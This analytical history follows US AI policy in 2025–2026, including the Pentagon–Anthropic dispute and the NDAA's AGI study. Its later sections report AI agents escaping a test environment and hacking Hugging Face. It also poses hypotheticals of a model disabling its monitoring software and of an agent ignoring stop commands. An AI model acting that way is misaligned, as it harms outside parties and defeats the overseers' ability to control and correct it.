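### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. The plan set goals for agencies but did not bind them, as McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* pointed out.

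Much of America's AI Action Plan is what one would expect from Vance's speech. The plan says that the United States is in a race for global dominance, that Biden's actions were "dangerous", and that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy". It recommended that NIST delete all references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI's risks, but it did not list catastrophic risk among the topics to delete.

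America's AI Action Plan later admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, "are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. The plan therefore proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on three problems.

- Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers.
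- Control is the design of safeguards that keep an AI system within set limits, even if it behaves badly.
- Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand people who try to trick it.

Researchers who worry about loss of control work on the same three problems because they want to know, for example, whether a model is deceiving its overseers and whether the overseers could stop it. The White House gave a different reason, that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict, but the research could serve either purpose.

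The plan also put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan said such risks might appear "in the near future". It argued that dangers in American models would show what foreign adversaries were about to acquire, since American companies were ahead. This made testing part of the competition with China, and the plan encouraged agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to do the tests.

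To guard against biological weapons, the White House plan would require institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the sequences and the customers. Anyone who wants to make a virus from scratch may need to order such DNA. The plan called for enforcing the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the administration could accept a compulsory safety rule when the danger was familiar and the rule did not apply to AI developers.

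The plan does not contain the terms "AI safety", "AGI", "catastrophic" or "loss of control". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, but the plan applies the word to AI models only in a proposal to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The plan does include a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could cover nearly anything.

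Rivalries among Trump's supporters may explain the mixture. Hausenloy had described accelerationists and national security hawks as separate factions around the White House, and some of the hawks wanted rigorous testing to keep the United States ahead of China. A plan that scorned bureaucracy but included a long list of security tests could satisfy both factions. This is an inference from the text, and none of the three signatories has given this explanation.

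Much of the plan also had support outside the administration. ARI considered many of its provisions part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. But it expected partisan divisions to deepen because of the proposals to withhold money from states with strict AI laws and to buy only "objective" language models. The House Science Committee (2026) noted that many recommendations in an earlier bipartisan House report matched the plan, including those on AI evaluations.

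### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks turned from policy to the motives of people who gave warnings. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Platformer). Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulators for its own benefit. Sacks was alleging that Anthropic frightened the public to obtain rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. His attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" came the next month.

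Neither statement was an order or mentioned civil servants, but Sacks advised the president on AI and had signed the Action Plan. An official who reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about a dangerous model could now expect some colleagues to suspect ties to the company or to the donor network Sacks had described. Sound test results would not fully protect the official, because the suspicion concerned motives.

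### The order against state laws

Trump took his strongest legal step against AI regulation on 11 December, when he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money, and the order told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

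The order went further than the July Action Plan, in which the White House proposed withholding funds from states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Congress had already removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. Vivek Chilukuri, commenting on the plan in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025), thought the administration was seeking a similar effect through federal funding.

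Trump could direct federal agencies in this way, but he could not override a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and he asked his advisers to draft a bill.

His main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he claimed might force AI models to give false answers. He did not mention laws on catastrophic risk, but he also did not exempt them from the proposed bill, as he did laws on topics such as child safety and data centres. The Commerce Department was also to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, which could include a law requiring them to publish safety plans. But Trump did not oppose all disclosure, since he asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a single national standard for it.

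The administration also applied the policy to its own party, where some legislators wanted AI rules too. By spring 2026, according to Platformer, officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

### The administration's case and the replies to it

The administration made a serious argument that safety rules entrench large companies. In Paris, Vance said that the firms most eager for regulation were often already ahead. A giant company can pay for the lawyers and auditors that compliance requires far more easily than a start-up can. Vance cited Europe's data protection law, saying that some small firms had blocked European users to avoid the expense. When a market leader asks for regulation, officials should therefore ask who would benefit.

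But lawmakers can write rules that apply only to the largest developers, as Biden did when he set his reporting threshold at a level of computing power few companies could afford. Some of the biggest firms, including Meta and Nvidia, opposed such rules. Hausenloy reported that large technology companies spent a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024, so the opponents of regulation had interests to protect too. A company that would profit from a safety rule may still be right about the danger, but its self-interest is a reason to check the claim independently, which requires government testers.

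The administration also argued that doomers had been wrong before. In August 2025 Sacks said they had predicted that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, several companies had models of similar ability, and people still had to direct them. If forecasters keep predicting a disaster that doesn't happen, a government has good reason to give their next forecast less weight.

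Sacks, however, was addressing only the scenario in which AI models improve themselves. A terrorist could use AI to make a weapon without that happening, and a forecast with no date is not wrong just because the event has not happened yet. In its own plan, published a few weeks earlier, the White House had predicted new security risks in the near future. By May 2026 the government regarded Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security risk because it was good at breaking into software, and officials were again considering whether to review models before release.

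China was the reason the administration gave most often for moving fast. The argument was that if American companies waited for permission while Chinese companies pressed ahead, the United States could lose its military advantage and its influence over how the world uses AI. A government that cared less about safety might then control the most powerful systems. Senator Ted Cruz said more bluntly that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

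Hausenloy replied that it is "no good beating Beijing if, by winning, the US loses control of advanced systems". The strength of that reply depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much time precautions would take. A test that runs alongside a company's normal preparations causes far less delay than a pause in development. Trump's own view of Chinese competition also varied. According to the Internet Governance Project, he called the Chinese model DeepSeek "a very good development" when asked whether it was a threat to national security.

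The administration's best argument was that Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and then won the election. Career officials are supposed to carry out an elected government's lawful policies, including ones they dislike. If a president thinks the previous administration spent too much effort on bias and too little on Chinese models, he is entitled to change what staff work on and what their office is called.

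Most critics accepted that. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under Biden, told Axios that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a new policy, they would do best to keep the "nonpartisan staff who can help execute on the mission". A president can decide that a risk is worth taking, but he needs an accurate account of it to decide well. Officials could easily mistake the change of priorities in the 2025 orders for a warning about which findings were welcome, even though the orders did not direct anyone to falsify a test or hide its result.

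### Britain's change of name

Britain also dropped the word "safety" in 2025, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Fortune reported that the institute would no longer deal with bias or the spread of disinformation by AI. Britain had also declined to sign the Paris declaration.

In Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and a centre-left Labour government renamed it, the reverse of the parties' roles in the US. So dislike of the word "safety" was not limited to Americans or to the right. Governments of different parties could decide that "security" better described work on weapons and cyberattacks, or that a testing body should stay out of arguments about bias and speech.

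The comparison is limited because the two decisions were not independent. Britain acted within days of Vance's speech, when it had good reason to want friendly relations with Washington, and may have been adapting to American politics rather than reaching the same view on its own.

The names also differed, in that the public can still tell from "Security" that the institute deals with dangers, but not from "Standards and Innovation." Lutnick presented the American change as a rescue from censorship. The move from safety to security was therefore at least partly international, but the accusation of censorship against the people who had done the work came from American politics.

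### Which subjects remained acceptable

American officials could have drawn the following conclusions by the end of 2025. The middle column summarizes what the administration wrote. The right-hand column is inference, not a finding about what officials thought.

| Subject | Written position in 2025 | Likely reading by an official |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons | CAISI's main focus, and a task in the Action Plan | Safe to raise, especially with test results |
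| Backdoors and censorship in Chinese models | Two of CAISI's tasks | Welcome |
| Unpredictable behaviour in American models | A reason for research on interpretability and control | Acceptable as a problem of reliability |
| Loss of control and AGI | No specific task and no prohibition | Uncertain |
| Misinformation and unequal treatment by AI | Terms for NIST to delete, and state laws to challenge | Risky |

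Even the permitted subjects were not clearly defined. Caleb Withers, another CNAS commentator, did not envy the civil servants who would have to apply the rule on ideological bias, because such bias "can be in the eye of the beholder". The term "demonstrable risks" is also open to interpretation, since officials may disagree about how much evidence it takes to demonstrate a risk.

Suppose a government tester finds an American model switching off the software that monitors it. The tester could report that the model is too unreliable for military use, which fits the Action Plan, or that the behavior is an early sign that people might lose control of more capable models. Both could be true, but a senior official would learn only from the second report that the problem may grow as models improve. In 2025, the second report was also more likely to get the tester called a "doomer".

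## The Pentagon's AI-first policy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the preference for speed that Vance had expressed in Paris into orders for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Seven weeks later, after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of its AI, he and Trump moved to cut the company off from government work and described its caution as left-wing ideology. Congress had just ordered the Pentagon to study AGI and how people could override it.

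### From "dominance" to a monthly report

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) on 9 January and addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, including the heads of its combatant commands. He began with Trump's January 2025 order on AI "dominance" and told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January.

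Hegseth made the broad political aim of "dominance" specific by naming projects and setting dates. He chose seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles, and wanted a single accountable leader for each. Every month the projects must demonstrate progress to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must measure how fast they deploy AI, rank a longer list of other projects "by speed and impact", and arrange for the forces to get new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Officials will review the funding of any military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI.

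Hegseth also made it harder to refuse that office data. Anyone who does must justify the denial to Michael within seven days. Hegseth told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in a statute and send other obstacles to senior leaders for a quick decision.

The policy doesn't require anyone to hold an opinion about catastrophic AI risk. A project leader who privately shares Amodei's fears must still show progress every month. Career officials and officers therefore carry out a political preference through ordinary management, whatever they think of it.

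### What Hegseth meant by "alignment"

Hegseth seemed to go much further when he wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he used "alignment" as AI researchers do, he was telling the armed forces to accept AI systems that might not do what people wanted, which is one way a loss of control could begin.

But he did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he used forms of it in the more ordinary sense of documents agreeing with each other. He called his order "aligned with" the AI Action Plan, and he wanted existing guidance to align with his directives. The disputed sentence also comes in a passage on learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates. So "imperfect alignment" may only mean that offices have not finished coordinating their plans.

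Hegseth may still have meant the term in its technical sense, since the strategy was about AI and his technical advisers probably knew the term. The sentence alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon accepted a risk of losing control of AI. Hegseth's comments on testing matter more to the people who look for such problems.

### Testing as an obstacle

In the memorandum, Hegseth called for an end to "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Three days later, at the Texas launch site of Musk's company SpaceX, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies" that stood in the way of AI progress, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing as "operational risks", not just bureaucratic inconveniences.

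Hegseth seems to have counted some testing rules among the "blockers" he wanted removed. Literally, "blockers to" testing are things that hold testers up, such as a shortage of data, and removing them would help testers. But he ended the list in his memorandum with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests a broader meaning. The official account of the speech also suggests this, since its writer summarised him as wanting to eliminate "naysayers" whose work puts barriers in the way.

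The unclassified memorandum calls for measures of how fast AI is delivered, how much people use it and what it contributes to missions, but not of failures that testers catch. Suppose an engineer testing an AI agent for one of Hegseth's projects finds that it occasionally keeps going after an operator tells it to stop, and she asks for four more weeks to find out why. That month's speed figures will show the delay, but none of the measures will show any accident her work prevents.

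A staff officer who consults other offices before a decision may also look unsuited to wartime, even with a sound reason to wait. Hegseth included "equities", the Pentagon's word for those offices' interests, among the "subjective questions" he said to approach as if at war. The superiors who judge the officer's conduct also write the evaluations on which promotion depends.

These pressures are inferred from the incentives Hegseth created. In the memorandum, he did not mention loss of control or order anyone to hide a failed test. The engineer could borrow his language and report an agent that ignores a stop command as an operational risk.

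### The case for moving fast

The department replies that delay also kills people. If an AI system could spot an incoming drone sooner, soldiers who wait a year for it face a danger that won't appear in any test report. Hegseth said in his speech that the country was "playing a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences", DefenseScoop reported. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Michael argues that the military has long used too little AI.

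Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, made a similar case in September 2026 in reply to calls for a slowdown. He accepted that any new technology carries risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* (2026). He also said up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform. Before it opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI.

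The argument works well for a tool whose benefits the military can measure and whose failures stay small. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that most of the workforce receives within a month of its release, because one fault could appear in many places at once. Stanley's figures measure how quickly people adopted AI, but not whether it saved lives or how often it went wrong.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

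American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits over the dispute. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without a person deciding to.

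In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Michael that one reason was that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

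Hegseth's January memorandum made the Pentagon's negotiating position general policy by giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Michael could then hardly concede the point to Anthropic without making an exception to the secretary's rule.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created because it feared attacks on military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

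Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" run by people with no idea of the real world, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

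Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment only after that, and dated it 2 March. The formal designation came on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here".

The ban later proved narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

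### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 (Pentagon purchasing) | Section 4713 (federal purchasing) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Spring 2026 | Judge suspended the designation and the wider bans on 26 March | Judges refused in April to suspend the designation |
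| Main ruling | Designation and bans unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Later position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Government opposed a rehearing on 18 November |

In the California case, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter a model after the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon had raised no such concern in the record until the dispute became public. She also found it hard to reconcile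 a real fear of sabotage with the government's discussions with Anthropic about its new model, Mythos.

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic, which they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against judicial interference in how the military obtained vital AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

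In September the majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a news report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, so the split was not between the parties.

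Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the full court to agree to the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

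### The contract and the charge of ideology

The contract dispute was over who decides which lawful military uses of an AI model are safe, as Lin had described it in March in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The Pentagon held that commanders answer to an elected president and should not need a supplier's permission to carry out a lawful operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. Even an officer who is very worried about AI might find that unacceptable during an attack.

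Anthropic argued that a manufacturer knows what its product cannot do reliably and may decline to sell it for that purpose. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, so the dispute could have ended with a cancelled contract.

Neither position is inherently partisan, since a Democrat could object to a private company setting limits on the armed forces and a Republican could object to the mass surveillance of Americans. When Trump and Hegseth used the terms "radical left" and "effective altruism", they therefore added nothing to the contractual argument, but told the public what kind of people they thought had made it.

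In 2024 some NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano's appointment at AISI because of his ties to effective altruism, but he got the job. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth invoked effective altruism when he announced an official penalty against Anthropic. The appeals court did not need that accusation to rule for the Pentagon. Its ruling supports Hegseth's position on the risk posed by Anthropic's restrictions, but not his claims about the company's motives.

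### What the case means for an official

The case is a poor guide to what would happen to an official who warned about loss of control, because Anthropic's two limits were about other dangers. Mass surveillance is something people would do with AI, and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude might make fatal mistakes, not because it might escape human control. The case moved closer to that subject in November 2026, when a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court not to rehear it and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

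Officials also have less legal protection than Anthropic. As Lin explained, the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways the First Amendment would forbid for the general public. If an employee is punished for speaking on a matter of public concern, a court weighs the employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its offices effectively. Lin did not think this test applied to Anthropic, because the government had done far more than end a contract, but she found that the company would have won under it.

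She also contrasted Anthropic's case with a federal employees' union's lawsuit against Trump. An appeals court had found too little evidence of retaliation in that lawsuit because the hostile remarks appeared in talking points that accompanied Trump's order, not in the order itself. An official whose superiors gave a neutral reason for a penalty would probably have a harder time proving retaliation than Anthropic, whose punishment came with insults from the president.

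Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood how AI might be misused catastrophically. The brief is evidence of what people in the industry feared, but it does not establish that anyone in government kept quiet.

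The government was still willing to hear some warnings from Anthropic after the penalty. The company briefed senior officials across several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. On 17 April Amodei held talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". Journalists reported at about the same time that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. An official who warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks that month would have been raising a danger the White House was already discussing with Anthropic, whose staff the president had called "leftwing nut jobs" seven weeks earlier.

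### The law that requires a study of AGI

Congress gave Pentagon officials a reason to discuss AGI that is unrelated to Anthropic. The annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, ordered the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The main deadlines in US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) are as follows.

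- By 1 April 2026, the secretary had to establish the committee.
- At least once every three months, the committee must meet.
- By 31 January 2027, the deputy secretary must send Congress a report on its findings and publish the unclassified part.
- On 31 December 2027, the requirement ends.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, four under secretaries and the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Congress chose members who can change what the military buys and how it trains.

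They must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". They must also forecast how the technology might develop and study what America's adversaries might do with it. Congress also told them to assess how commanders would keep oversight of operations that use advanced AI, and "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". That is very close to asking whether people could lose control of AI, although the section does not contain the phrase "loss of control".

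Congress did not define AGI, as Lawfare pointed out, so members could disagree about when a system comes near it. But the term is at least distinct from "super intelligence", which the federal government now uses for AI in general, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). An officer who wants to discuss a machine that outperforms people may now be clearer using the statute's term, AGI.

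There is little public evidence of what the committee has done. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the April deadline or that the committee has held a meeting. The committee may be working privately because much of its subject is sensitive, or the department may have let the deadline pass. The report due in January 2027 should make this clearer.

Even so, the law changes how an official can raise the subject. The engineer whose AI agent ignored a stop command can write that Congress has told the department to assess whether people can override advanced AI, and that her test result bears on that question. She does not have to say that she fears a catastrophe. A colleague who thinks AGI is a fantasy could send the same memo, because it appeals only to a legal duty.

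She can also cite another section of the act to support the testing itself. In that section, Congress ordered a team to write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive either duty because it can waive only requirements that are not in a statute.

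The protection is limited, however. Congress required the committee to study AGI but did not give lower-ranking staff a right to submit evidence to it. Congress also asked for guardrails to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The committee's members also have other orders to follow. Michael belongs to the committee because of his post, and Hegseth made him responsible for the board that removes barriers. The committee's co-chair, the deputy secretary, receives the monthly reports on speed.

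## How the White House position moved during 2026

While Hegseth was telling the armed forces to adopt AI faster, other parts of the government were becoming more cautious about its hacking abilities. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to believe these could be a serious threat, and in June President Trump asked companies to let the government assess new models before release. But in September he fiercely attacked warnings that AI might take over or kill people, though a month later his new AI task force commissioned a report that would cover the control of AI models.

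### Mythos and the return of testing

Anthropic and OpenAI held back their newest models that spring because they were so good at breaking into software. According to Frazier, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and found that an attacker with little skill could use them for extensive cyberattacks. The companies found the same in their own tests. American officials could also judge for themselves, because the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

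This evidence was unusually strong by the standards of AI disputes, and it concerned a danger that security officials already understood. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that Mythos had "spooked the federal government", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model to about 120 companies instead of 50. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's products because of the Pentagon dispute, while others were trying to give more agencies access to Mythos.

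In early May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI said they would give the government early access to their models, which CAISI would review. Platformer pointed out that Trump was reviving a Biden-era idea that his own officials had mocked.

The new policy was about hacking, so evidence from Mythos explains it better than politics does, though politics may have helped. Sacks, the most prominent critic of "doomers" in the White House, had recently left his post as AI adviser for a seat on the president's council of science advisers, but he went on advising Trump. Public anger about data centres was also putting the administration at odds with its own voters, but a president responding to that anger would more likely have done something about electricity bills.

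Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. The government's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists it as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", which does not include the word "safety". Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

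The policy was a drastic change from Vance's speech in Paris, but not from what Hassett had said in May about proving models safe. Companies could decline the review, and it did not cover open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Sanger and Volz called the system "full of loopholes" in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy job at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in June, said technology executives would hear about a possible new policy and call the president to complain, and the policy would then be changed or dropped. Garcia was speaking generally, so his account does not establish that executives weakened the June order.

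Officials spent the summer working out how the reviews would operate. The Los Angeles Times reported that the details were classified, and in August Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many were still confidential. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the government was testing only for skills such as hacking or also for signs that a model might deceive its overseers.

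### The summer break-ins

In July OpenAI discovered that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its own models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

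With Mythos, officials had worried about what a criminal or a foreign spy might do with a powerful model. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out an attack that nobody had authorised. The attack fell short of a loss of control, but it was much closer to the danger that people called "doomers" had been describing.

If evidence alone had determined policy, the government should have reacted at least as strongly to the break-ins as it had to Mythos. It did very little in public for two months. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July urging the government to establish international safeguards. In mid-September, Sanger and Volz still found "almost no substantive response" in Washington to the summer's warnings. Officials may have been doing more in secret, because the new review system was classified.

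At a security conference in Washington on 10 September, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, talked about keeping AI out of the hands of "people who would do us harm" but did not directly address the agents that had broken loose. In the same week, a senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that, among Trump's advisers, Cairncross's office and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were the most worried about AI improving itself unchecked. The source added that "most of the administration is accelerationist."

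The evidence that Cairncross was hiding his fears is weak. The source was anonymous and worked in an industry with a stake in the outcome, and a speaker at a cybersecurity conference has ordinary reasons to talk about adversaries. Better evidence that people in the White House held back comes from former officials, who told Sanger and Volz that some there wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump.

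### The September campaign

When asked that same day whether he worried about AI causing human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any," and added that his concern was losing the AI race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had posted a warning that attracted more than 150 million views. Two days later Amodei called for a slowdown, and Musk and Altman supported him.

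On 14 September Trump replied with posts calling an AI takeover a "hoax". He argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. But he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and ended one post with a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He did not say whom he meant, and an official with access to a worrying test result could easily have thought the warning included them.

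The Pentagon joined in, promising "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic apparently made by AI. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, traced the graphic to an account named for the department's chief technology officer post, which Emil Michael holds.

The September slogan contrasted a movement with loyalty to the country. Hegseth's attack on Anthropic in February had referred to particular conduct, but the slogan did not. It appeared on the official account of an office where career officials and officers work. An engineer there who donates to malaria charities on effective altruist advice might reasonably have wondered whether the slogan implied she was disloyal.

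The memo tying Amodei to effective altruism reached the White House the following week. Its writer, who worked outside the White House, claimed that the movement put "foreigners over citizens". Amodei says he is not a member. Curi and Caputo linked the attacks to the midterm elections but also found signs of personal dislike. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird".

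Nothing published in those weeks suggested that AI had become safer, so politics explains the harsher tone better than evidence does. But Trump may not have changed his mind. Days before the "hoax" posts, he had told a reporter that "we'll always have something to stop them", and he may already have thought so in June, when he signed an order on a narrower danger. Many computer scientists also think the warnings are exaggerated. That view supports calling the warnings wrong or premature, but not calling them a hoax, which alleges dishonesty.

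Sacks combined both kinds of criticism. He raised a serious objection to what the companies wanted, writing that those frightened by their own models should slow down on their own, without asking for exemptions from competition law or a new approval process. He then claimed that their real worry was being sued after a damaging cyberattack.

### A dialogue, an accord and a new name

Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The administration had first shown interest in negotiating safeguards with China months before the September campaign, in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos.

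Trump did not sound enthusiastic about the talks. He had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted with Xi's. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That position is compatible with holding talks, since rival governments can warn each other of accidents without agreeing on rules. But an official preparing for the talks could not be sure how much the president wanted from them.

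Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments on controlling their most advanced models and having outsiders audit them. Amodei signed less than a week after Axios revealed the memo against him. Vance attended and praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

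The accord suited the White House. Events that summer had shown that companies needed better control of their AI agents, and many voters and lawmakers were demanding action. By making the promises voluntary, Trump could respond without giving up his opposition to regulation.

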